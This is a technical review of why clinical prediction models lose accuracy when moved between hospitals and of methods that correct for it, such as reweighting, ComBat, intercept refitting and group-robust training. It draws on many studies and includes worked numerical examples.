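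One study tested tumour classifiers on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. It used an existing image network to turn each image into a list of features. For each hospital, it trained a linear model on these features to detect tumours, then tested the model on images from the other four. The study's method for breaking down the loss in accuracy attributed most of it to the change in P(x), the distribution of inputs.

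This result doesn't show that the hospitals had different kinds of patients, because a different scanner or stain leaves traces in the images and can also change P(x). When that happens, the weights may depend on a few source images. Zhang and colleagues report some variance in their weights.

The split also depends on the assumption that the image causes the label, which is based on the fact that pathologists assign labels by looking at images. In a simple linear example, a change in the inputs and a change in the labels can produce exactly the same loss, so the performance figures alone are not enough to tell which change is responsible.

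In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied two models that used tabular data. They estimated how much each variable contributed to the discrepancies in performance.

| | Hospital readmission within 30 days | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
| Source | General patients, one hospital | Nebraska |
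| Target | Heart-failure patients, same hospital | Louisiana |
| Records (source, target) | 3,750 and 3,750 | 3,000 and 6,000 |
| Accuracy | 70% to 53% | 84% to 66% |
| Main part of the drop | Distribution of inputs | Relation between inputs and label |
| Largest contributors | Two diagnoses related to drug use | Annual income |

The readmission model was applied to a new group of patients within the same hospital, so this isn't strictly a transfer between sites. Using one hospital makes the attribution to P(x) more believable, because both groups presumably had the same laboratory and record system. Nearly every input had a significantly different mean in the two groups, so tests for a shift would not have identified the cause. The hospital's clinicians could explain the two diagnoses. More than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

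For the insurance model, Feng and colleagues suggest that the same income means something different in two states with different costs of living. Differences in the states' eligibility rules seem at least as likely an explanation, since these rules link income directly to the label. Either way, the model lacks an input that would account for the difference.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) offers a general reason for the contrast between images and tables. People label images consistently wherever the images come from, so most shifts in image data are changes in P(x). Tables often lack variables that affect the outcome, and P(y|x) changes when those variables do. The readmission case is an exception to this tendency.

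### Logistic models in new hospitals

Studies that test a logistic model at another hospital often report calibration separately from AUC. They refit the outcome on the model's own logit. The slope of this fit is 1 if the predictions are spread correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme. The intercept is negative if the predicted risks are too high overall. If A's model is correct, the theory described earlier predicts a pattern for each kind of change:

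| Only change at B | Intercept | Slope | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offset in everyone's reading | Not 0 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Label shift | Not 0 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Strict covariate shift | 0 | 1 | May change |
| Noisier readings | May change | Usually below 1 | Usually lower |

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*, built a model from 536 patients in Shanghai to predict who would stay in hospital for more than four days after lung surgery, then tested it on 626 patients in Seoul. *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* applied a model from one hospital to 127 patients at another. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* covered 328 dialysis patients at four centres and, for each centre, tested a model trained on the other three.

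| Model | AUC at the source | AUC elsewhere | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay after lung surgery | 0.71 | 0.62 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Hospitalization for heart failure | 0.73 | 0.65 | −0.53 | 0.81 |
| Medication discrepancies in dialysis | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

None of these results looks like a plain offset, or like strict covariate shift with a correct model. The lung surgery result is the most convincing. On 184 later patients in Shanghai, the model had an AUC of 0.72 and a slope of 1.11, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the failure in Seoul. The type of operation may explain some of that failure. Surgeons removed a whole lobe of the lung in 13% of the Shanghai training cases and 53% of the Seoul cases, so the model had to extrapolate.

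The heart-failure model predicted more hospitalizations at the new hospital than occurred, although the two hospitals had similar hospitalization rates. Its calibration slope there was 0.81, but only 29 of the new patients had the outcome, so the slope may not differ from 1. The dialysis model was probably overfitted, and its AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.79 across centres with 70 to 100 patients each.

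Some models perform almost as well at new sites. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, a logistic model had an AUC of 0.769 on its training data from four hospitals and 0.753 when each hospital in turn was left out of training.

*Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reported an AUC of 0.82 and a calibration slope of 0.95, and found no sign that either varied between hospitals more than chance would explain. The calibration intercept did vary. An offset or label shift would produce this pattern, but the evidence for either is weak because most of the variation came from one hospital with few patients.

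Some failures that seem to result from moving a classifier also occur at the site where it was trained. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* moved models between two American collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC and eICU. A random forest trained on eICU missed most or all deaths in MIMIC at a fixed threshold, but it had already failed this way on eICU's own patients. A logistic model caught 18 of 33 deaths in MIMIC and wrongly flagged 33 of 77 survivors.

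### Matching the patients, and comparing the weights

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (*Rethinking external validation for the target population*, 2026) tried to remove the effect of P(x) directly. They used records of 10,693 patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals; 3.3% of the patients died within 30 days. For each hospital, they fitted a logistic model to data from the other four and compared its Brier score at that hospital with its score on held-out patients from the other four.

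Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the score was worse at hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5. When they weighted each new hospital's patients to resemble the training patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that differences in P(x) had caused most of it. The gap remained at hospital 5, where they suspect a change in P(y|x).

The Brier score can differ between hospitals even when the model's predictions are correct, because the score depends mainly on the death rate when deaths are rare. If all patients in a hospital had the same risk and the model predicted that risk exactly, the score would be 0.030 at the 3.1% death rate of the training hospitals for hospital 4, and 0.037 at hospital 4's own rate of 3.9%.

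The same arithmetic weakens the explanation Azizmalayeri and colleagues give for hospital 5, which is that its death rate was 2.8% after weighting, compared with 3.4% in the training data. A lower death rate would normally improve the Brier score. The hospital also had only about 45 deaths, so the difference in rates could be due to chance.

*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared the fitted weights of models trained separately at four Boston hospitals in the same health system, using 52,237 hospital stays. The average F1 score, which combines the share of readmissions found with the share of predicted readmissions that are correct, was 0.661 when models were tested at their own hospital and 0.616 when they were tested at another. Re-weighting for differences in the inputs did not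 improve the score.

The table gives odds ratios for readmission within 30 days, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Input | Massachusetts General | Brigham and Women's |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra day of stay | 0.981 (0.978–0.984) | 1.013 (1.005–1.023) |
| Substance use disorder | 0.403 (0.375–0.433) | 1.084 (0.820–1.431) |

Longer stays were associated with fewer readmissions at one hospital and more at the other. This reversal may reflect a change in P(y|x), but covariate shift alone could also produce it, because a logistic model fits a straight line, and lines fitted to different parts of the same curve can slope in opposite directions. That explanation works less well for substance use disorder, which is either present or absent and so has no curve to fit.

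These models also had little accuracy to lose, since at three of the four hospitals the logistic model's AUC was no higher than 0.6 on the hospital's own patients. A random forest trained at McLean Hospital ranked Massachusetts General's patients almost as well as one trained there, so the relation between inputs and readmission must be partly the same at both hospitals.

### Causes that lie in how hospitals work

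Lasko and colleagues argue that clinical models should be expected to fail when moved to a new site. They separate experimenters' mistakes from causes inherent in clinical data. One common mistake is to let information about the outcome leak into the training inputs. For instance, a developer may cut off septic patients' records at the onset of sepsis but keep whole hospital stays for everyone else. The model then learns that signs of approaching discharge mean no sepsis, which is useless for a patient whose future is unknown.

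Another mistake is to use a model to answer a question it was not trained to answer. A 1997 model estimated the risk of death for pneumonia patients who received normal hospital care, but its developers wanted to know who could safely go home. Patients with asthma had a low risk in the data because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care, but their risk at home would have been much higher. Comparing P(x) between hospitals would not reveal this problem.

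The simplest inherent cause of failure is that whatever causes the disease is more common at one site than at the other. Lasko and colleagues give more attention to each site's practices, which determine how and when staff take a measurement, and on which patients. Suppose doctors at site A order a creatinine test only when they suspect kidney trouble. Patients without a result are then mostly healthy, and A's model learns to give them a low risk. At site B the laboratory closes at weekends, so patients without a result are those who arrived on a Saturday or Sunday, and a missing result goes with a higher risk. Re-weighting A's records cannot correct this. Subtracting an offset cannot either, because there is no reading to subtract it from.

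Differences in how sites record data can have a similar effect. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* tested a model at six sites that shared a data format. Each site used a different set of codes for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic, and the model seemed able to use only the training site's codes. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* likewise found that differences in how two hospitals reported the progress of labour lowered the AUC of a model that used those reports.

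Zhu and colleagues examined one such difference, in how blood pressure was recorded. In Shanghai, the record system stored blood pressure every five minutes, and anaesthetists corrected false values. The Seoul data were a nearly continuous raw signal. At first, low blood pressure seemed more common in Seoul. After the researchers summarised the Seoul signal in five-minute steps and kept only the time of the operation, 71% of Seoul patients had no low blood pressure by the study's measure, close to the 68% in Shanghai. Much of the apparent difference between the patients had therefore come from the recording. This adjustment did not make blood pressure a useful predictor in Seoul, so the model's failure there had a different main cause.

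The outcome may also have been measured differently. It is unclear from the Shanghai records when the hospital began counting days or how it rounded the total, while the researchers calculated the Seoul stays from exact times. With a four-day threshold, this difference could change some patients' labels.

### Does visible covariate shift predict the rest?

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examines whether the size of the change in P(x), which can be measured without outcomes, helps predict the size of the change in P(y|x). It uses data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, giving 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Most of the studies estimated the average effect of a treatment, and none tested a classifier.

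Adjusting for age, gender, education and similar covariates was not enough to generalize a result from one site to another. Prediction intervals that assumed strict covariate shift contained the target site's estimate less often than they should have. Sometimes they did worse than intervals that assumed no shift, because they understated the remaining uncertainty.

The sizes of the two shifts were nevertheless related. Let φ be one participant's contribution to the estimated effect, and m(x) its average at the source for people with covariates x. Jin and colleagues measure the shifts as

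covariate shift = √(average over covariates of (difference in means / source standard deviation)²)

conditional shift = |E_T[φ − m(x)]| / (source standard deviation of φ − m(x))

If two covariates differ between sites by 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, the covariate shift is 0.22. In most comparisons the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift, and it tended to be larger where the covariate shift was larger. The pattern depended on dividing by the standard deviations.

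The conditional shift can exceed the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues suggest treating the ratio of conditional to covariate shift as roughly normal. If the standard deviation were 0.75, for example, the conditional shift would be smaller than the covariate shift in about 82% of cases and within about 1.5 times the covariate shift in 95%.

One proposed explanation for the pattern is that each site re-weights many small groups of people at random. Observed and unobserved characteristics would then shift by similar amounts, measured in standard deviations. The conditional shift tends to be smaller because some of the variation in φ comes from the randomised treatment, which doesn't shift. A model of patient risk has no randomised treatment, so the same theory would predict covariate and conditional shifts of about equal size.

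Jin and colleagues limit their finding to sites that try to do the same thing and differ by accident. The finding may fail if one site recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. Hospitals often differ in such systematic ways, so the covariate shift between them is at best a rough guide to how much P(y|x) might have changed.

### Measurement shift and concept shift can look identical

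Even complete data from both hospitals may not reveal why P(y|x) changed. Suppose B's patients are like A's, but its analyser reads 0.3 mg/dL too high. B's readings are then 0.3 mg/dL higher than A's, and the true logit for a given reading x is 2x − 5.6 instead of 2x − 5. The same shift in readings and the same logit would result if B's analyser were accurate and its patients really had 0.3 mg/dL more creatinine, but better care divided their odds of death by 1.82.

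These two explanations give the same joint distribution of readings and deaths, so no number of patient records can distinguish them. All the decompositions described above would return the same result for both, although one is a measurement shift and the other combines a change in patients with a concept shift.

Subtracting 0.6 from A's logit is right for B's current predictions whether B's analyser is at fault or its patients receive better care. If the laboratory recalibrates the analyser, the correction becomes wrong only if the analyser was at fault. Other models that use creatinine would also need a correction in that case, but not necessarily if B's patients receive better care.

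Telling the two apart takes an intervention or outside knowledge, such as matched blood samples. Lasko and colleagues describe a model that used retinal scans to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on its original type of scanner and 46% on another. The model's first stage marked the layers of tissue in the scan, and its second stage made the decision from those layers. When its developers retrained only the first stage on scans from the new machine, the error rate fell to 3%. The relation between tissue and referral had therefore not changed, and the change of scanner had caused nearly all of the added errors.

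## Tests of methods that correct for differences between sites

The developers of the retinal model could repair it because they knew the scanner had changed and had scans from the new machine to retrain on. A hospital that adopts a model often knows less, and may have only unlabelled readings, a few outcomes, or no data yet. Each of these situations allows different corrections.

### Weighting with unlabelled data

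Density-ratio weighting needs only inputs from the target. Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tested it on 1,431 patients with sepsis and 1,600 without, all from eICU, an American intensive-care database. The task was to detect the onset of sepsis from six vital signs, such as heart rate and temperature. Because eICU hides exact locations and dates, they created the shift themselves. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the patients by blood pressure, then trained on one part and tested on the other.

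| Weights | AUC, logistic | AUC, random forest | AUC, neural network | Brier, logistic | Brier, random forest | Brier, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.773 | 0.694 | 0.250 | 0.185 | 0.210 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.684 | 0.791 | 0.706 | 0.211 | 0.182 | 0.236 |
| RuLSIF | 0.707 | 0.778 | 0.715 | 0.224 | 0.184 | 0.234 |
| Random forest as site classifier | 0.676 | 0.773 | 0.715 | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.207 |
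| Logistic site classifier | 0.680 | 0.782 | 0.711 | 0.235 | 0.182 | 0.209 |

RuLSIF estimates a modified density ratio whose denominator mixes the two densities, which keeps the weights from growing without limit.

Weighting helped logistic regression the most. Without weights, its Brier score was 0.250, the same as predicting 50% for everyone, and kernel mean matching lowered it to 0.211. The random forest improved by at most 0.018 in AUC and 0.003 in Brier score. This fits the theory that weights help mainly when a model has the wrong form. But the unweighted random forest beat every weighted logistic model, so switching to a more flexible model helped more than adding weights. For the neural network, two methods improved the ranking of patients but made the Brier score worse.

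The gains are also uncertain because the test set held only about 170 patients, a number inferred from the patient counts that Gao and colleagues give for their other experiments.

They also replaced the test labels with unrelated ones to imitate concept shift. Weighting did not help, and could not have, because the inputs had not shifted and the correct weights were therefore all 1. In the Boston readmission study described earlier, which used real hospitals, re-weighting for differences in the inputs did not improve predictions either.

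### Centring each site's data

Centring subtracts each site's own mean from its inputs, and standardising also divides by the site's standard deviation. Centring removes a constant measurement offset between two sites if they have the same mix of patients, but it can do harm if the mix differs, as in the earlier example of subtracting the difference between two means.

A single input is enough to show why. Let its mean be 2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the share of positives rises from 50% to 80% and nothing else changes, a classifier that predicts the positive class above 0 is still 97.7% accurate, but the overall mean rises from 0 to 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 from every input moves the class means to 0.8 and −3.2, and

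accuracy = 0.8 × Φ(0.8) + 0.2 × Φ(3.2) = 83.0%

The classifier now misses 21% of the positives instead of 2%. Standardising would give the same accuracy, because dividing by a positive number doesn't move any input across 0.

Centring isn't necessarily worthwhile, even when the new site has a real offset. In this example, centring gives 83.0% whatever the offset, while the uncorrected classifier does better for any offset between −1.2 and about 3.0, so centring helps only when the offset is large.

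Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, provides real examples. Researchers often summarise a recording by the covariance matrix C of its channels. Re-centring replaces each matrix with

C̄^(−½) C C̄^(−½)

where C̄ is the average matrix for that person or site. Every person or site then has the identity matrix as its average. For Gaussian signals with mean zero, the same operation is the optimal transport map from signals with covariance C̄ to uncorrelated signals with variance 1.

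*Physics-informed and Unsupervised Riemannian Domain Adaptation for Machine Learning* (2024) describes re-centring as the preferred way to reduce differences between people and datasets in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands. In experiments with these interfaces, each person usually performs every task about equally often, so the class proportions hardly differ.

Age prediction is harder, because some sites recruit older people than others. In *Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation on EEG data*, Mellot, Collas and colleagues (2024) predicted age from the recordings of 1,564 people at 14 sites in nine countries. They trained on some sites and tested on the rest, with five different choices of training sites. Without correction, the model's errors were larger than those from predicting each site's mean age for everyone at that site. Re-centring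 made the results worse on all three measures, because a site's average matrix is related to the age of its participants and re-centring removes that information.

Two other corrections did best. One shifts all the predictions for a site by a constant so that their average equals the site's mean age. The other, GOPSA, re-centres each site only part of the way:

C̄^(−α/2) C C̄^(−α/2), with α between 0 and 1

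For a new site, GOPSA sets α so that the average prediction matches the site's mean age. It had a lower average error than the constant shift for all five choices of training sites, but a clearly better R², the share of variance explained, for only three. Both methods require the new site's mean age, which Mellot and colleagues estimated from half of its participants. An average outcome is often easier to get than individual labels, but unlabelled data doesn't include it.

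### ComBat

ComBat tries to avoid this problem by allowing for known differences between people before it estimates a site's offset. According to *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020), it comes from the analysis of gene expression, where laboratories process samples in batches, and researchers later adapted it to brain scans. Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, write its model for one brain region as

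measurement = α + β·c + γ + δε

where c holds a person's covariates, such as age and sex, and ε is random variation with standard deviation σ. The offset γ and the scale factor δ belong to the site. ComBat estimates and removes them in five steps:

1. Fit α and β by least squares to the records from all sites together.
2. Subtract α + β·c from each measurement and divide by σ, which gives a standardised value z.
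3. For each site and region, calculate the mean and variance of z.
4. Pull each of these estimates towards the site's typical value across all regions.
5. Subtract the site's offset from z, divide by its scale factor, multiply by σ and add α + β·c back.

The fourth step steadies the estimates when a site has few people. For the offset, it gives

γ* = (nτ²γ̂ + δ²μ) / (nτ² + δ²)

where n is the number of people at the site and γ̂ is the mean of z for the region. μ and τ² are the mean and variance of these means across regions. For example, let γ̂ = 0.5, μ = 0.2, τ² = 0.04 and δ² = 1. With 20 people the estimated offset is 0.33, and with 200 it is 0.47. The variance estimate works similarly, but Jodoin and colleagues found that a poor starting value could still distort it with more than 100 people.

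ComBat assumes that age and the other covariates have the same effect at every site. A scanner that multiplies every measurement by 1.1 breaks this assumption, because it makes the change with age 10% steeper. ComBat has no site-specific slope, so it leaves most of this error in the slope uncorrected. It also works badly when the sites' age ranges barely overlap, because it cannot then separate age effects from scanner effects.

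In ordinary ComBat, adding a site changes the corrected values for all existing sites. Jodoin and colleagues therefore recommend aligning each site separately with one large reference site, whose values stay fixed. This suits a hospital that adopts an existing model, because the scale of the model's inputs stays the same.

### When ComBat knows the label

In the centring example, ComBat without covariates would treat the extra positives as an instrument offset and subtract it. Including the label as a covariate solves this, because ComBat then compares positives with positives and negatives with negatives, and finds no offset. But this requires the very labels that the classifier is supposed to predict.

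The label can then leak into the corrected inputs. If a site's measurements have twice the usual spread within each class, the fifth step halves each record's distance from the mean of its own class. The true label determines which mean a record moves towards, so the classes become easier to separate than they would be in practice.

*Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) shows that when class proportions differ between sites, the apparent benefit of ComBat comes from leakage of the true labels. The paper's alternative, PrettYharmonize, corrects each record several times, assuming a different label each time, and bases its prediction on the differences between the results. On brain scans and clinical data, it performed about as well as the methods that used the true labels.

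In *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, the best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.639 from brain measurements when every site contributed to both the training and the test data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. After ComBat, the accuracy of all the models fell almost to chance. Accuracy was also near chance, with or without ComBat, when each site's data were used only for training or only for testing. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers had used differences between sites to learn which ones had more patients with depression, and that no usable signal remained once ComBat removed those differences.

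Many evaluations measure only how well a correction hides the site:

- *Harmonization Benchmarking Tool for Neuroimaging Datasets* (2022) detected site effects at 43% of the points it analysed in brain scans. Scaling each site's images reduced this to 27%, and ComBat reduced it to zero, although the paper notes that its detector may simply have missed the effects that remained.
- In *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection*, a variant of ComBat lowered the F1 score of a site classifier from 95% to 23%.

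These results confirm that ComBat removes site differences from the data, but not that it makes diagnosis more accurate. In the centring example, making the sites' means identical lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points.

### Site-specific normalisation in federated learning

Hospitals in federated learning can each normalise their own data, which in neural networks often means keeping batch normalisation local. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each internal feature and divides by its standard deviation. The hospitals share the network's other parameters, but each uses its own means and standard deviations, which a new hospital can calculate from unlabelled records. FedRobust instead trains one shared model for a range of shifts.

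Local normalisation standardises the network's learned features separately for each site. Like other per-site standardisation, it suits differences between scanners but works less well when hospitals differ in how many of their patients are ill.

*Distributed Harmonization* (2024) adapts ComBat to the federated setting and adds a version that groups similar sites so they can share a correction. In tests on brain scans from 18 sites, both versions made it harder to identify a scan's site with logistic regression, but this doesn't show that diagnoses improve.

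### Refitting the intercept and slope

Refitting the intercept of a logistic classifier is the exact counterpart of the constant shift that worked for age, and it removes the 0.6 that B's analyser adds to every logit. B can estimate this correction by choosing the intercept that makes the average predicted risk equal to the observed death rate. This requires only its patients' inputs and the number of deaths, not a record of who died.

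In the centring example, refitting the intercept after the share of positives rises to 80% would move the threshold to −0.35 and raise accuracy from 97.7% to 98.3%. Centring lowered accuracy to 83.0%.

The estimate of the new intercept is noisy when there are few outcomes. For patients with a true risk of 11.9%, outcomes from 100 patients give a standard error of about 0.31, half the size of the correction. With 1,000 patients it is about 0.10. Estimation error adds roughly 1/(2n) to the average log-loss, where n is the number of patients, and leaving the offset of 0.6 uncorrected adds 0.022, so refitting should start to reduce the loss after about 23 patients. That is a theoretical minimum, since there is a 5% chance that none of the 23 would die, and the best-fitting intercept would then be minus infinity.

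Refitting the slope as well multiplies every logit by a constant, which corrects a scale factor in a model with one input. If B's analyser multiplies every reading by 1.2, the model's logit L should become L/1.2 − 0.83. With several inputs, one slope is usually not enough, because an error in creatinine changes only part of the logit.

Neither refit changes the ranking of patients unless the slope turns negative. Refitting the lung surgery model that failed in Seoul would correct its overconfident probabilities but leave its AUC at 0.62.

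### Adjusting the individual weights

A more flexible correction lets some of the weights change too. Maity, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning*, assume that

logit P'(y = 1 | x) = logit P(y = 1 | x) + β·T(x)

where T(x) is a short list of terms chosen in advance. If T(x) is just 1, the method refits the intercept. If it contains 1 and every input, it can correct any mixture of offsets and scale factors in a logistic model's inputs, because the true logit at B is still a linear function of the readings. The source model itself can be of any kind. B treats that model's logit as fixed and estimates β by ordinary logistic regression on its own labelled patients.

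Maity and colleagues prove that the classification error from estimating β shrinks with √(d/n), where d is the number of terms in T(x) and n is the number of labelled target records. Adjusting every input therefore needs many more labelled records than refitting the intercept.

They tested the method by predicting death within ten years in UK Biobank. The source was 233,810 participants who described themselves as White, and the target was 10,699 who described themselves as Asian. The logistic model used 34 inputs and all 561 products of two different inputs. The adjusted version kept the source weights for the products and refitted the weights for the 34 inputs on Asian participants. They adjusted the random forest by adding a linear correction to its logit. The table shows results for Asian participants.

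| Model | Deaths identified | Survivors identified | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, White participants only | 68% | 77.5% | 0.769 |
| Logistic, Asian participants only | 64% | 76.2% | 0.751 |
| Logistic, adjusted | 74% | 75.0% | 0.773 |
| Random forest, White participants only | 50% | 84.2% | 0.814 |
| Random forest, Asian participants only | 48% | 84.8% | 0.805 |
| Random forest, adjusted | 82% | 70.1% | 0.814 |

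The adjusted models had the highest balanced accuracy, but their AUC was hardly better than the unadjusted source models'. The adjusted random forest found more deaths because it flagged more people, and refitting the intercept alone might have had much the same effect. Every percentage in the deaths column is a multiple of 2, which suggests that the test set contained about 50 deaths. If so, the adjusted logistic model found three more deaths than the source model. The comparison is also between groups of people within one study, not between hospitals or instruments.

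### Group-robust training

A developer with data from several hospitals may want a model that works at a new one without any adjustment. The usual approach is to pool all the records and train on them together. Group-robust training instead minimises the average loss at the hospital where it is highest:

min over the model of max over sources l of [average loss at source l]

Training for the worst-case mixture of the hospitals in the training data leaves each patient's readings unchanged, whereas training against a Wasserstein ball can move them to impossible values. The drawback is that the hospital with the highest loss may just have the least predictable outcomes.

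Suppose 10% of patients die at one hospital and 30% at another of the same size, and the model has no useful inputs. Pooled training predicts a risk of 20% for everyone, which gives average log-losses of 0.36 at the first hospital and 0.64 at the second. Group-robust training predicts 30% for everyone, which lowers the second hospital's loss to 0.61 but raises the first's to 0.44. At a new hospital with a death rate of 15%, the robust model would do worse than the pooled one.

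*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the group-robust method for a target with unlabelled data. It takes P(x) from the target and lets only P(y|x) vary among mixtures of the sources. In a numerical example with two sources, it had a lower worst-case loss than pooled training or the original group-robust method. Because the method minimises worst-case loss, this result is little evidence of how it would perform at an actual hospital.

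### The eICU comparison

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared pooled training with group-robust training and six other methods. The six include CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the network's internal features across sources, and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between sources.

The eICU task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 30,680 stays. The models were trained on data from three regions of the United States and tested on data from the South. In two further tests, they were trained on chest X-rays from two American collections and tested on X-rays from PadChest, which comes from outside the United States. The table shows AUCs.

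| Test | Trained on the target | Pooled | Group-robust | Six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, eICU South | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.866–0.876 |
| Eight X-ray findings, PadChest | 0.894 | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.794–0.857 |
| Pneumonia, PadChest | 0.841 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.600–0.756 |

No method beat pooled training in eICU, but there was no loss to recover. Pooled training already did better than a model trained on the South's own patients, presumably because it had more records. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using this test to judge the methods. In an earlier eICU study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) similarly found that one model trained across many hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with a model retrained on each hospital's own data.

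The X-ray results are stronger evidence against these methods, because moving to PadChest did reduce performance. CORAL had the highest AUC for pneumonia, 0.756, but pooled training's result varied so much between runs that the advantage is uncertain. CORAL did slightly worse than pooled training when the task covered eight findings.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a misleading feature to the eICU data. It matched the label for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the test region. Pooled training had an AUC of 0.31, and the other methods reached 0.32 to 0.40. Performance improved much more when they chose each model's settings on a separate region where the feature was uninformative. Pooled training then reached 0.68, and the best method reached 0.73. A developer who can get labelled data from one more hospital may therefore gain more by using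 it to choose the settings than by changing the training method.

### Tests with larger differences between hospitals

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) tested the methods across hospitals that differ more than those within eICU. They used 334,812 intensive-care stays from eICU, the Boston collection MIMIC, and one collection each from Amsterdam and Switzerland to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

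Moving a model from one collection to another lowered its AUC by as much as 0.21. Models trained on three pooled collections usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on any one of the three. This suggests that eICU is an easy test because it includes more than 200 hospitals, so most hospitals in the test region probably resemble at least one in the training data.

Although there was a real loss to recover, none of the five correction methods consistently beat pooled training. VREx raised the AUC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on the Swiss data but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.656 on eICU. Group-robust training was never significantly worse than pooled training and was significantly better in 2 of 12 tests, but its largest gain was 0.015. Because the significance threshold was 10%, chance alone could explain one of the two better results.

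Pooled models often overestimated risk even when they ranked patients well, so they still needed recalibration. Death rates ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in Amsterdam, a threefold difference in odds. Rockenschaub and colleagues also show that a model can keep its AUC at a new site and still do worse than one trained there. A sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC, but a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 on MIMIC.

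More recent studies report some gains. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) tested methods across institutions in eICU on a different task, predicting readmission. The ordinary model was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.513. Seven existing methods reached 0.540 to 0.602, and the paper's own method, UdonCare, reached 0.621. A reference model free of the shift had an AUC of 0.693. So eICU can be a hard test after all if the outcome depends more on the hospital, as readmission plausibly does. But UdonCare beat the best existing method by only 0.019, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary model, and its own developers ran the comparison.

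The largest recent test covers 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, penalise a model if its average error differs from zero at any source. For linear regression, training minimises

Σ over all patients of (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ over sources of [number of patients × (average error)²]

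With γ = 1, the method is ordinary pooled regression. A larger γ discourages the model from relying on inputs that make its predictions too high for some hospitals and too low for others. Londschien and colleagues also developed a version for boosted trees.

For predictions of creatinine 24 hours ahead, the boosted version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% for four of the nine databases and by about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, which differed most from the training data. These gains are small, but for some databases they were as large as the gain from doubling the number of local patients available for training. They depend on a good choice of γ, however, and cross-validation on the training hospitals typically chose values between 1 and 4, which were too small for the most unusual targets.

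A method for one specific kind of shift also looks promising. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict death, when staff would next order tests, and which tests they would order. When trained on weekday admissions and tested on weekend ones, the network was more robust than one that ignored the pattern of testing. Since both groups came from the same hospital, it is unclear how well the method would handle the larger differences in practice between hospitals.

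### How many local patients replace the external data

Once B has some outcomes of its own, it can combine them with the external model instead of choosing one or the other. Londschien and colleagues did this for linear models by minimising

Σ over B's patients of (error)² + α‖w − w_A‖²

where w_A are the weights learned elsewhere. A large α keeps the new weights w close to the external ones, and α = 0 ignores them. For a yes-or-no outcome, the log-loss replaces the squared error. For boosted trees, they kept the structure of every tree and updated only the values at its ends.

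As the number of local patients grew, the best choice shifted from using the external model unchanged to refitting it, and then to training a model only on local data. For most of the general adult databases, the external data was as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and it stopped being useful once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For the children's hospital, it was only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting creatinine or lactate.

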